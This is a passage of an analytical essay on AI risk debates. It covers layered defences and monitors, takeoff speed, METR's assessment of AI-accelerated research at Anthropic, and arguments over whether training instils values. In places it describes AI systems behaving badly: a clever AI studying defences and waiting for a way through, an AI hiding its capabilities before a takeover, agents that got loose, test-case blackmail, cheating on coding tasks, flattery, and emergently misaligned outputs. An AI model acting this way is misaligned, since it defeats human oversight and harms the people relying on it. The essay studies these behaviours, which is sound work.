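Sandberg argued in the January 2026 debate that "approximate safety" may be achievable even if perfect safety isn't. Mindplex reports that Yudkowsky's opponents there favoured a "Swiss cheese" model, in which every layer of protection has holes but the holes rarely line up. They also spoke of a "technological immune system", with vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against harmful AIs.

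In theory, several imperfect defences can together stop nearly all dangerous failures. Suppose a company trains its AI to behave well, has another AI monitor it, limits what it can access, and employs people who can shut it down. If each layer stops 80% of dangerous failures and the layers are independent, the share that gets past all four is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%, which is one in 625.

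But the layers may not be independent. The monitor might be a copy of the AI it monitors and have the same blind spots, and the staff might believe whatever the monitor reports. Suppose that 5% of failures get past every layer for such reasons. Each layer could still stop 80% overall, but slightly more than 5% of failures would get through, about thirty times as many as with independent layers. If all four layers missed exactly the same failures, 20% would get through, and three of the layers would add no protection.

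An adversary makes things worse because it can keep trying. With a 0.16% chance each time, it would have about an even chance of succeeding within 433 attempts and an 80% chance within a thousand. People can prevent this by shutting the AI down after the first blocked attempt, so a quick response may help more than a fifth layer. But a clever AI would study the defences and wait until it found a way through, rather than making attempts at random.

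Yudkowsky replies that no layer will stop a superintelligence. The layers share a weakness, since people designed all of them to stop things they could imagine. An 80% success rate against today's AI is little evidence of how well a layer would work against a system far more intelligent than its guards. This argument is strong when applied to superintelligence, but it gives little reason to neglect layers now, since they could catch failures in the weaker systems that researchers hope to learn from. Sandberg's approach also needs people to stop making AI more powerful once the layers begin to fail.

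### Drexler's AI services

Drexler questions whether a superintelligence has to be a single agent. In 2019 he proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that could together do any task, including developing new systems. Agents would be one of many things these systems could produce. Each system would do a limited job with limited resources. To design a bridge, for example, people could have one service propose designs, another look for faults and a third estimate costs, then choose a design themselves.

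This also answered the idea that AI must rewrite itself to improve quickly. One service could suggest better training methods while others tested them, so research could accelerate without any system changing its own goals. Drexler expected people to have less use for a self-improving agent even as one became easier to build.

Some of this looks right today. Companies sell AI as a service, run many copies on separate jobs and use one model to check another's work. People used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, which was a hard but bounded task. But the specialised services mostly turned out to be one general model with different instructions. Customers also want agents that can work for a long time without asking permission, because approving every step is slow.

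The agents that got loose at OpenAI are a more serious problem for Drexler, since giving them limited tasks evidently didn't limit their behaviour. His picture is still useful as advice, since developers can restrict an agent's time, access and contact with other agents. But they will have to do so deliberately, and often at some disadvantage to themselves.

Drexler also thinks AI could make bargains between rival powers more attractive, because there would be much more to share. Suppose two countries each hold half the world's wealth, and AI makes that wealth grow a thousandfold. If they share the gains equally, each country's wealth doubles about ten times. A country that seized everything would get only one more doubling and would risk war. Drexler calls agreements that leave everyone much better off "Paretotopian", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

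This is persuasive if governments mainly want to be rich. Many also want to be ahead of their rivals, or fear that a rival will break the agreement once the rival is strong enough. Governments would need a way to check on each other, and Buterin's chips might help because they would apply equally to every country.

### Losing control without a takeover

Dispersed AI could still push people aside gradually. Jan Kulveit, the critic of successionism, and his colleagues set out this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AIs took over most of those roles, institutions could prosper without serving people. People could still vote, but a government that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would have less reason to listen to them.

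People could lose control to AI without any AI plotting against them. A company replaces its managers because AI managers are cheaper, and its competitors do the same to survive. An official relies on AI advice because it is usually better. Each decision may be sensible, and defences against hackers or plagues would not prevent the overall loss of control. Spreading power might even make it harder to stop, because a single authority could keep people in charge even where AI would work better or more cheaply, while a competitor that did so would fall behind. Hanson is fairly relaxed about such a future, but he relies on people keeping their property after they lose their influence.

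Buterin saw much of this problem in 2023. He wrote that humans in Iain Banks's Culture novels, who live comfortably under benevolent AIs, are little more than pets. He also thought that people giving orders to superintelligent machines would soon lose out to rivals who let the machines decide. His answer is to build AI as a tool for now, then gradually connect it more closely to human brains. This plan has the same difficulties as Kurzweil's merger, and AI is developing much faster than brain implants.

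In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he has seen to letting AIs take charge is either worse or too unstable to last. Buterin and Drexler could reply that people can still write rules that keep humans in important jobs and give them a share of the wealth. People would have to write these rules fairly soon, while governments and companies still need human workers.

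## How fast and how concentrated takeoff will be

The speed of takeoff determines how long people have to write such rules, and the size of the leading project's lead determines whether rival governments and companies can still bargain over them by then. Writers on AI risk often treat these two questions as one, partly because their word for the most dramatic kind of takeoff, "foom", covers both. In a foom, a single AI improves itself within weeks or even hours until it is far more capable than everything else. But a takeoff can be fast or concentrated without being both. Ten companies could all reach superintelligence in the same year, or one project could take twenty years to reach it while a treaty kept everyone else out.

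### The foom debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about foom on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated it again live in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, and MIRI published the exchange as an ebook in 2013, according to LessWrong.

Yudkowsky started from the fact that human researchers can improve their tools but not their own brains. An AI able to do AI research would be improving itself, and each improvement would help it find the next one sooner. He calls this recursive self-improvement. He also thought a few deep insights might separate a program that soon gets stuck from one that keeps improving, so a small team with the right insights could overtake the rest of the world. Scott Alexander, who followed the debate as a reader, recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Yudkowsky expected the process to take between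 a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

Hanson thought of intelligence more as a collection of many useful tools and pieces of knowledge than as one thing. People invented gears, then steam engines, then railways, and each invention helped with the next, but nobody took over the world with any of them because everyone else could buy or copy it. He expected AI projects to get most of their improvements from each other in the same way. A project that kept its discoveries to itself would miss out on everyone else's and fall behind.

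Hanson too expects an AI economy to grow extremely fast, so he wasn't defending a slow takeoff in any ordinary sense. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether one mind or a whole economy would drive the change.

In a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argued that past growth rates are a poor guide once the researchers themselves change. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every eighteen months. If the engineers thought a million times faster, they would do eighteen months of thinking in 47 seconds, and the next doubling should take less than eighteen months. It would take longer than 47 seconds, because factories and laboratory tests would run no faster than before. People still disagree about how much those slower steps would delay progress.

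### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano took over the case for gradual change with a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows roughly 3% a year and takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Even his "slow" takeoff would therefore feel very fast.

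His reason is that before anyone builds a remarkable machine, somebody can usually build a slightly worse one that is still worth having. By the same reasoning, he thinks AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. He accepts that this process leads to runaway growth, but denies that it will start with a jump. He isn't certain of that, and told Alexander he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

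In Christiano's version of takeoff, everyone would see the revolution coming. Governments could react and researchers could test weaker systems, but nobody would control the outcome. In a foom, experts might still think AI was thirty years away on the day it arrived, and if its makers could control it, whoever had it would control everything.

In a debate with Christiano in late 2021, Yudkowsky argued that useful AI might not show up in economic output. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years, but an AI could destroy the world without their approval. An AI planning a takeover might also hide its capabilities, so that little seemed to change until it acted.

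He also doubted that the underlying progress would be smooth. A country either has a nuclear bomb or it doesn't, and the Wright brothers succeeded by building the first aeroplane that flew, rather than a bigger version of one that didn't. His favourite example was the human brain. Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans about four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

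Christiano admitted that the gap between chimpanzees and humans was awkward for his view. He replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so it could easily have missed a simple change that would have made them much better at it. AI companies, he argued, are trying to make their systems useful, so if a simple change would make a product ten times better, they will find it early and leave few such changes for a later system to stumble on. Yudkowsky partly agreed, but he didn't think this made a smooth takeoff likely.

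Christiano's reply seems good for abilities that companies want and can measure. The atomic bomb is also weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's view than he suggests. Physicists ran the first reactor chain reaction in 1942, nearly three years before Hiroshima, so a few specialists had plenty of warning. But almost nobody else did, and that might matter more to the comparison.

Each man could keep producing examples for his side. Chess programs improved gradually, while AlphaGo was a sudden leap over earlier Go programs. Rationalists call this exchange of comparisons "reference class tennis", and it doesn't settle the disagreement.

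### The growth equation

A simple equation makes the disagreement clearer. Let *I* stand for how good AI is at AI research, and suppose that it grows like this:

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*^*a*

The left-hand side is how much ability AI gains per year. *c* sets the general pace, and the exponent *a* measures how strongly each increase in ability speeds up the next. Better AI finds improvements faster, which raises *a*, but researchers use up the easy ideas first and experiments still need chips and time, both of which lower it.

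Suppose *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 1 per year, so that AI improves equally fast at the start whatever the exponent is.

| *a* | *I* after *t* years | Time to double | Time to grow eightfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 10 months | 3 years 8 months | 61 years |
| 1 | e^*t* | 8 months | 2 years 1 month | 6 years 11 months |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*) | 6 months | 10½ months | 12 months, less about nine hours |

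When *a* is 1/2, AI never stops improving, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. When *a* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. When *a* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity after exactly one year. Nothing real becomes infinite, so limits on chips, energy or experiments would have to slow growth at some point. The equation doesn't show where that point is, and it might be far above human ability.

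The dispute about speed is mainly about the exponent *a* and how long it stays above 1. Yudkowsky thinks *a* will stay high long enough for AI to leave humanity far behind. Christiano can also accept an exponent above 1. If world output followed the same equation with *a* at 2, its doublings might take eight years, then four, two and one, as he predicts. With *a* at 3, they would take sixteen years, then four, then one, and his prediction would only just hold. It would fail if *a* were higher than 3, or if somebody found a new method that raised *c* overnight.

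The exponent also explains Buterin's point that growth faster than exponential widens the gap between rivals. If *a* is 2 and one project starts at 1 while another starts at 0.9, the second reaches every level about six weeks after the first. But when the leader reaches 100, the follower is only at about 8. With *a* at 1, the leader would stay 11% ahead.

All this assumes that each project learns only from its own AI. If companies share, copy or sell their discoveries, as Hanson expects, then the *I* on the right-hand side is the whole industry's, and the companies advance more or less together even when *a* is high. So someone could agree with Yudkowsky about the exponent and with Hanson about who will have power.

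### How the 2008 predictions have done

Hanson was right that building powerful AI would take a large effort, since the basement team Yudkowsky pictured never appeared, but he wrongly expected brain emulations to come before other powerful AI.

They also disagreed about what makes an AI capable. Hanson thought it was mostly content, a huge stock of knowledge, while Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, the design of the mind that uses the knowledge. Language models offer some support for both views. They need an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson's view suggests, but a fairly simple general design learns nearly all the facts without anyone entering them by hand, which favours Yudkowsky. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company now relies on one general-purpose algorithm for both its products and its scientific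 work, where it used to have separate teams for problems such as protein folding. That looks more like Yudkowsky's picture than like a marketplace of specialised tools.

AI companies hire each other's staff and learn from published research, and so far this has kept them close, even though they don't trade parts of their systems as Hanson imagined. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model 53 points on an index that combines many tests, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and one more than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's previous large model had scored only 30. Google's recovery from so far behind is good evidence for Hanson, at least about the pace of progress up to now.

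It is weaker evidence about the future, because a gap of a few weeks matters much more once growth speeds up. The scores also leave out the models that companies keep for themselves. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes, points out that these are stronger than the public ones and that companies run them with far more computing power than any customer could. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

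### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. From April 2024, the best score rose almost twice as fast as it had in the previous two years. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI compared four measures of AI ability. On three, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration, so the size of the change depends somewhat on the measure.

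This episode partly supports each side. A new training method sped up progress for everyone who used it, which is the sort of thing Yudkowsky said an insight could do. But it made progress perhaps two or three times faster, not thousands of times, and rivals had their own reasoning models within months. AI wasn't yet doing much of the research, so the episode isn't an example of recursive self-improvement.

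### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about self-improvement is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The team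 was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

People outside the company can't check that guess. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited the evaluators in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might like to hear that its research is accelerating. On the other hand, METR took no payment, and Anthropic's public statements had been more modest than its private figures. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI wasn't yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97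 from one of the main indicators in the private version.

METR reviewed that August report separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The redactions are also a small piece of evidence about concentration. If Anthropic is right that the details would speed up its rivals, useful discoveries sometimes stay inside one company. But if one report could reveal those details, an employee who leaves might also take them to a rival.

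### Two explanations of the same curve

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread still in use, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers an explanation for Anthropic's recent speedup that doesn't depend on AI accelerating research. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't make a similar change of pace until late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration, because AI wasn't good enough at research then. So perhaps Anthropic got the full benefit of training on reasoning a year or so later than OpenAI did. If AI were now driving a second acceleration on top of the first, the best models should be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't.

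Another result fits this explanation. When METR's staff included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from a factor of about 2 to 1.4, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's staff suggested two other possible reasons for the lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

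Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out a one-off jump, because the newer internal models stay on the steeper trend. The public models alone could suggest that Anthropic made one big advance with Claude Mythos and then returned to its earlier pace. His argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the acceleration is already over, but it doesn't refute nostalgebraist, who agrees that the trend is steeper and disputes only the reason. The reason matters because a better training method might raise the pace only once, whereas AI that helps build better AI could keep raising it.

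Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes METR's explanation as roughly right and works out what follows. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The calculation goes like this:

1. AI gets better through better methods and through more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.
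2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the work, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers may need AI to multiply their work about tenfold just to keep up the new pace.

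Anthropic's staff said in polls that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. That is close to Cotra's figure, but the polls were informal emoji votes on Slack, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

The same calculation can support hope for a slower takeoff. If it takes ten times the work to double the pace, AI must become much more helpful for each further doubling. Cotra thinks it could, since AI systems improve along with everything else. She says that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The result depends on whether AI systems improve faster than ideas get harder to find, that is, whether *a* is above 1. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, among other things.

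### What Google DeepMind reported

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published a few weeks earlier in October 2026, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans were still involved.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of the Gemini models, sounded less cautious in November. He said that AI agents at the lab control a share of its computing power and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model, although Faisal reports that Kavukcuoglu thought full recursive self-improvement was still far away. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

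These statements may not contradict each other. The October finding covered the whole research process, from idea to finished model, which faster coding might not shorten much if everyone still has to wait for training runs. Kavukcuoglu also seems to have meant AI that helps scientists design and debug its successors, which is much less than AI that improves itself unaided. But he may just have been promoting his company's products, and companies have their own reasons to make safety reports reassuring.

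If AI is doubling Anthropic's pace and hardly changing Google's, Anthropic should pull steadily ahead. That would be the first real sign of the concentration Yudkowsky predicted. Google's recovery in September suggests the opposite, but it came too early to test whether Anthropic will pull ahead.

### The AI 2027 authors change their minds

Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published AI 2027, the scenario Buterin criticised, in April 2025. In it, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The authors wanted predictions that people could check, and they have revised them several times since.

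Their forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, as FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* shows. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July they had raised the figure to about 75%.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead published *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which moved their forecasts for an "automated coder" earlier. They define this as the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. New models had continued a fast rise in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete in tests, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him so much that he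 lowered his estimate of what an automated coder would need to do.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little in August, though it added a second method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. On 10 November, after METR's assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was already speeding up research as much as the authors' scenario had projected for five months later. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

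The forecasters deserve credit for publishing their mistakes and revisions. But a forecast that moves by a year or more because of one report, most of whose evidence is secret, is an unreliable guide to when takeoff will happen. Their two comparisons are also in some tension, since measurable progress was behind their scenario in July, while AI's contribution to research was ahead of it in November. AI may have become more useful to researchers than its test scores suggested, or METR's estimate may be too high.

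### What would favour each side

Measuring Anthropic's rate of progress again in a year or so would reveal a lot about the exponent. If progress had gone from twice the old rate to four times, without faster growth in computing power, that would suggest Yudkowsky's feedback loop is real and strong. If it had stayed at twice the old rate, that would favor nostalgebraist's explanation, as well as the idea that harder problems cancel out the help from smarter AI.

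Christiano's prediction requires the world economy to grow at something like 19% a year before AI transforms it completely, and nothing close to that has happened yet. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, there may not be time for it. His prediction about output could then fail even if AI itself had improved smoothly, because businesses and regulators take years to adapt. Yudkowsky's deeper claim, that AI progress itself will jump, needs different evidence. An important ability that appeared with no weaker version in earlier models would support it, while it would be weakened if researchers could always find an earlier version when they looked.

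As for concentration, Hanson would expect companies to keep overtaking one another, as those that fall behind catch up by hiring and copying. Yudkowsky's view would be more plausible if one company got so far ahead that its rivals couldn't catch up. Public scores might not reveal such a lead in time, since the leading company would have good reason to reserve its best model for its own research. To detect the lead, outsiders would have to compare unreleased models at several companies at once, and METR's assessment covered only one company.

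## Whether AI can be trained to hold human values

The speed of takeoff would matter much less if developers could reliably give an AI good values first. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how, because developers train an AI by scoring its behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Several writers who know his argument well reject this inference and think current methods already do much of what he says nobody can do. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments that bear directly on the dispute.

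### Reaching into the network

In 2023, Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher from Oregon State University, and Nora Belrose, who studies how neural networks work internally, published the essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply by the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic.

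Pope and Belrose compare controlling an AI with influencing a person. Parents, schools and governments can only talk to people, reward or punish them, and hope the right changes happen in their brains. Developers can adjust every connection in a network by the amount that brings the network's output closer to what they want. They can also test one AI thousands of times, with tricks, threats and bribes that would be risky to try on a human, and then reset it.

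They argue that this makes a secret plot hard to sustain, because training should take apart the connections that maintain the plot and reuse them for the task. Byrnes replies that people can harbour a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it.

The argument that training would remove an AI's tendency to plot works if plotting lowers the AI's score in training. It works less well for a tendency that becomes active only in situations that never come up in training, because the tendency then doesn't affect the score. An AI that schemed by behaving well in training would also score well.

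Pope and Belrose call neural networks "white boxes" because developers can see and change every number in them. Yudkowsky calls them "black boxes" because nobody can say what most of those numbers do. Both descriptions are accurate. Developers can train an AI without knowing what its numbers do, but they need to know this to check what the training did.

### Shard theory

In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), Pope and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposed a theory of where human values come from. In their example, a person sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward centre activates. The brain then strengthens whatever thoughts led to that moment, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a "shard", a drive that influences decisions in situations like the ones that formed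 it.

Turner and Pope picture a person's many shards as bidding for plans. A juice shard bids for plans that lead to juice, and bids more strongly when there is juice in the room. The person's actions depend on which bids win.

On this theory, reward shapes what a mind wants, but doesn't make it want reward itself. People who find their friendships rewarding usually come to care about their friends, and wouldn't give them up for a wire that stimulated their brain's reward centre. An AI that developers reward for helping people might likewise come to care about people. It would also have many drives, so one odd preference wouldn't necessarily control everything it did. Turner and Pope add that humans are the only minds known to have human values, and that humans got them through something like this process.

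Turner and several colleagues later looked for shards in a small network that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and they could redirect it by changing a few of the network's internal signals. This supports the idea that a network can have several competing drives that people can find and edit. The result also supports Yudkowsky, because training produced a drive toward the corner that nobody had intended.

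The theory leaves open which drive a reward will strengthen. Suppose a user presses a thumbs-up button whenever an AI pleases them. The AI might come to value pleasing people or getting the button pressed, and nothing in its training distinguishes the two. Human experience doesn't settle the question either, since most people love their friends but some become addicted to drugs that act on the reward centre directly. Paul Christiano agrees with Turner that training on a reward doesn't generally produce an AI whose motive is to maximise that reward. But he also says in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that probably no reward a developer could use in training would be safe for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to pursue as hard as possible. He is most hopeful about rewards that get smarter as the AI does.

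### Knowing and caring

Matthew Barnett makes a simpler case based on what language models already do. In 2023 he argued that GPT-4 could judge everyday moral questions about as well as most people, although MIRI's early writing had suggested that conveying human values to a machine would be one of the hardest parts of alignment. People can now ask a chatbot to help an elderly relative without worrying that it will interpret the request in a harmfully literal way.

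Yudkowsky answered that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but he worries that it won't care about them. A con artist can likewise understand what a victim values and use that knowledge to cheat them. Rob Bensinger had made this point in a 2013 post titled *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

Christiano mostly takes Yudkowsky's side here. He thinks an AI learns how the world works more reliably than it learns a habit such as being nice. Even if developers trained it on examples of what a nice person would do, he expects it would eventually learn to predict whatever process produced the examples, including the mistakes in them. Barnett can reply that chatbots not only describe human values but act on them millions of times a day.

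Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize, a company that makes training tasks for AI agents, developed this reply in an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The LessWrong user S.K. reposted the essay with objections between the paragraphs. The essay's main complaint is that the theory of alien goals can't be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares count a chatbot's bad behavior as evidence for the theory, but they say good behavior is "just not very much evidence about its internal state", because the company trained the chatbot until it talked that way.

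The Mechanize writers say that one could dismiss anybody's good behaviour this way. A colleague who brings homemade biscuits to the office might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second idea seriously without specific evidence. The comparison is unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares in one respect. People trust the colleague because they have background knowledge about humans that they lack about AIs, and because nobody adjusted the colleague's brain to produce the behaviour.

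Yudkowsky and Soares list real cases, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude in a test, cheating on coding tasks, flattery, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The Mechanize writers answer that these are all human failings, so they fit a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. S.K. offers some stranger examples, such as a version of ChatGPT obsessed with spirals, and points out that Hitler had human drives too, so they are not very reassuring in something powerful.

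The "human drives" theory is also about as hard to test as its rival. Humans have behaved in so many ways that almost any misbehaviour by a model will resemble something human. But the original argument does make a prediction about today's models, although the Mechanize writers say it doesn't. If training rewards whatever earns a good score, a model that learns the difference between a good score and what its developers want should sometimes do what scores well instead.

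### What evolution corresponds to

According to one argument, natural selection "trained" humans to spread their genes but produced creatures that use contraception. Applying this to AI requires matching the parts of evolution with the parts of AI training, and Pope thinks people match them wrongly. His essay on the subject won a $50,000 first prize from the funder Open Philanthropy in September 2023, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

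| | Human evolution | Training a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What does the selecting | Natural selection, by how many descendants survive | An algorithm, by a score that developers choose |
| What it changes | Genes, once a generation | Every connection in the network, at every step |
| Where values form | In a brain, which makes over a billion small updates in twenty years | In the network that the algorithm is adjusting |
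| What happens to the learning | Most of it dies with the person, though culture preserves a little | It stays in the network |

Natural selection therefore shaped people's values only indirectly. It adjusted the genes that build a brain, and the brain then learned its values from experience. The Mechanize writers say AI training is closer to the brain's learning. They argue that a child who grows up in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too. S.K. answers that cultures have condemned extramarital sex just as firmly but have had less success in preventing it. That seems right, and it suggests that teaching shapes people's sincere opinions more reliably than their conduct.

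Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also argues that ancestral and modern humans are more like two separate training runs on different data. This disputes the usual account, in which humans finished their training in the ancestral environment and then behaved badly when they encountered modern temptations such as ice cream. But a person who likes ice cream learned to like it by eating it. Pope concludes that the contrast between ancestral and modern humans doesn't show what one finished system will do when its surroundings change.

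The title refers to a fear that AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while its good behaviour fails to keep up, as human abilities leapt ahead of evolution. Pope attributes the human leap to culture. If a brain makes just two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while evolution makes one. Before culture, all that learning died with the animal. If culture saves even one part in ten thousand, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than genes change. AI developers don't throw away almost everything their systems learn, so Pope thinks they can't produce a comparable leap by starting to save it.

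*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* objects that this account is misleading about evolutionary history. Other animals also pass on what they learn. Young chimpanzees, for example, learn to use tools from their mothers, but chimpanzees' capabilities didn't grow rapidly as humans' did, so culture can't be the whole explanation.

Pope is more convincing than his opponents about how likely bad values are, but he goes too far in concluding that nobody should cite evolution for anything. Humans understand what natural selection selected them for, and hardly any of them care. This shows that a mind can know what shaped it and want something else, but a single case is little evidence of how often that will happen under a different process.

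Pope also predicted that existing safety methods would keep working as AI advanced. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent improvements in AI, and expected none of the techniques to clash disastrously with any of the improvements. His list left out the method that mattered most over the next three years, large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks a program can mark automatically. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Most of the worrying results below come from this method.

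Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because breeders choose what they want. He expects that humans bred to be friendly and accept correction would probably turn out that way across the current range of human abilities. If the smartest of these friendly humans carefully ran each new round of breeding, he thinks the method might not fail until abilities were far beyond that range.

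Breeding changes only genes, as natural selection does, yet it can produce a chosen trait. Soviet geneticists who bred foxes for tameness got foxes that seek out human company. The trouble with evolution may therefore have been that nobody was choosing the goal, more than that genes are a clumsy tool. But unlike a fox, a clever enough AI could work out that it is being tested and that bad behavior would keep it from being selected. Christiano himself calls the conclusion he draws from breeding tentative.

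### Narrow lessons with wide effects

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which tested whether training a model on a narrow task changes its behavior elsewhere. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. Then they asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. Training on the same code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

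Yudkowsky can point out that nobody asked for a model that wanted to enslave humans, and that GPT-4o's developers hadn't known that training it on a few thousand pieces of bad code would produce one. But the security-class result suggests that the model had learned something like "I am the sort of assistant who harms people", which is a very human generalisation. If bad traits are learned together, good ones may be too. Roughly for this reason, Yudkowsky said at the time that the result, which he hadn't expected, was possibly the best AI news of the year so far.

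According to *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), OpenAI has since used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and got better behaviour on several unrelated safety tests. OpenAI didn't release its data, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own and trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, for 100 rounds. Its behaviour improved in areas the training hadn't covered, and it also behaved better when users pressed it to play a bad character. The effect was much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

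Removing a bad trait can be harder than adding a good one. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Gemini had acquired these traits from a "teacher" model whose answers it was trained to imitate. Deleting the examples that showed a trait often didn't remove it. Deleting some small sets of prompts altogether made no difference either, but having a different teacher answer those prompts removed the confusion and the blackmail. They still don't know what in the remaining data passed on the traits.

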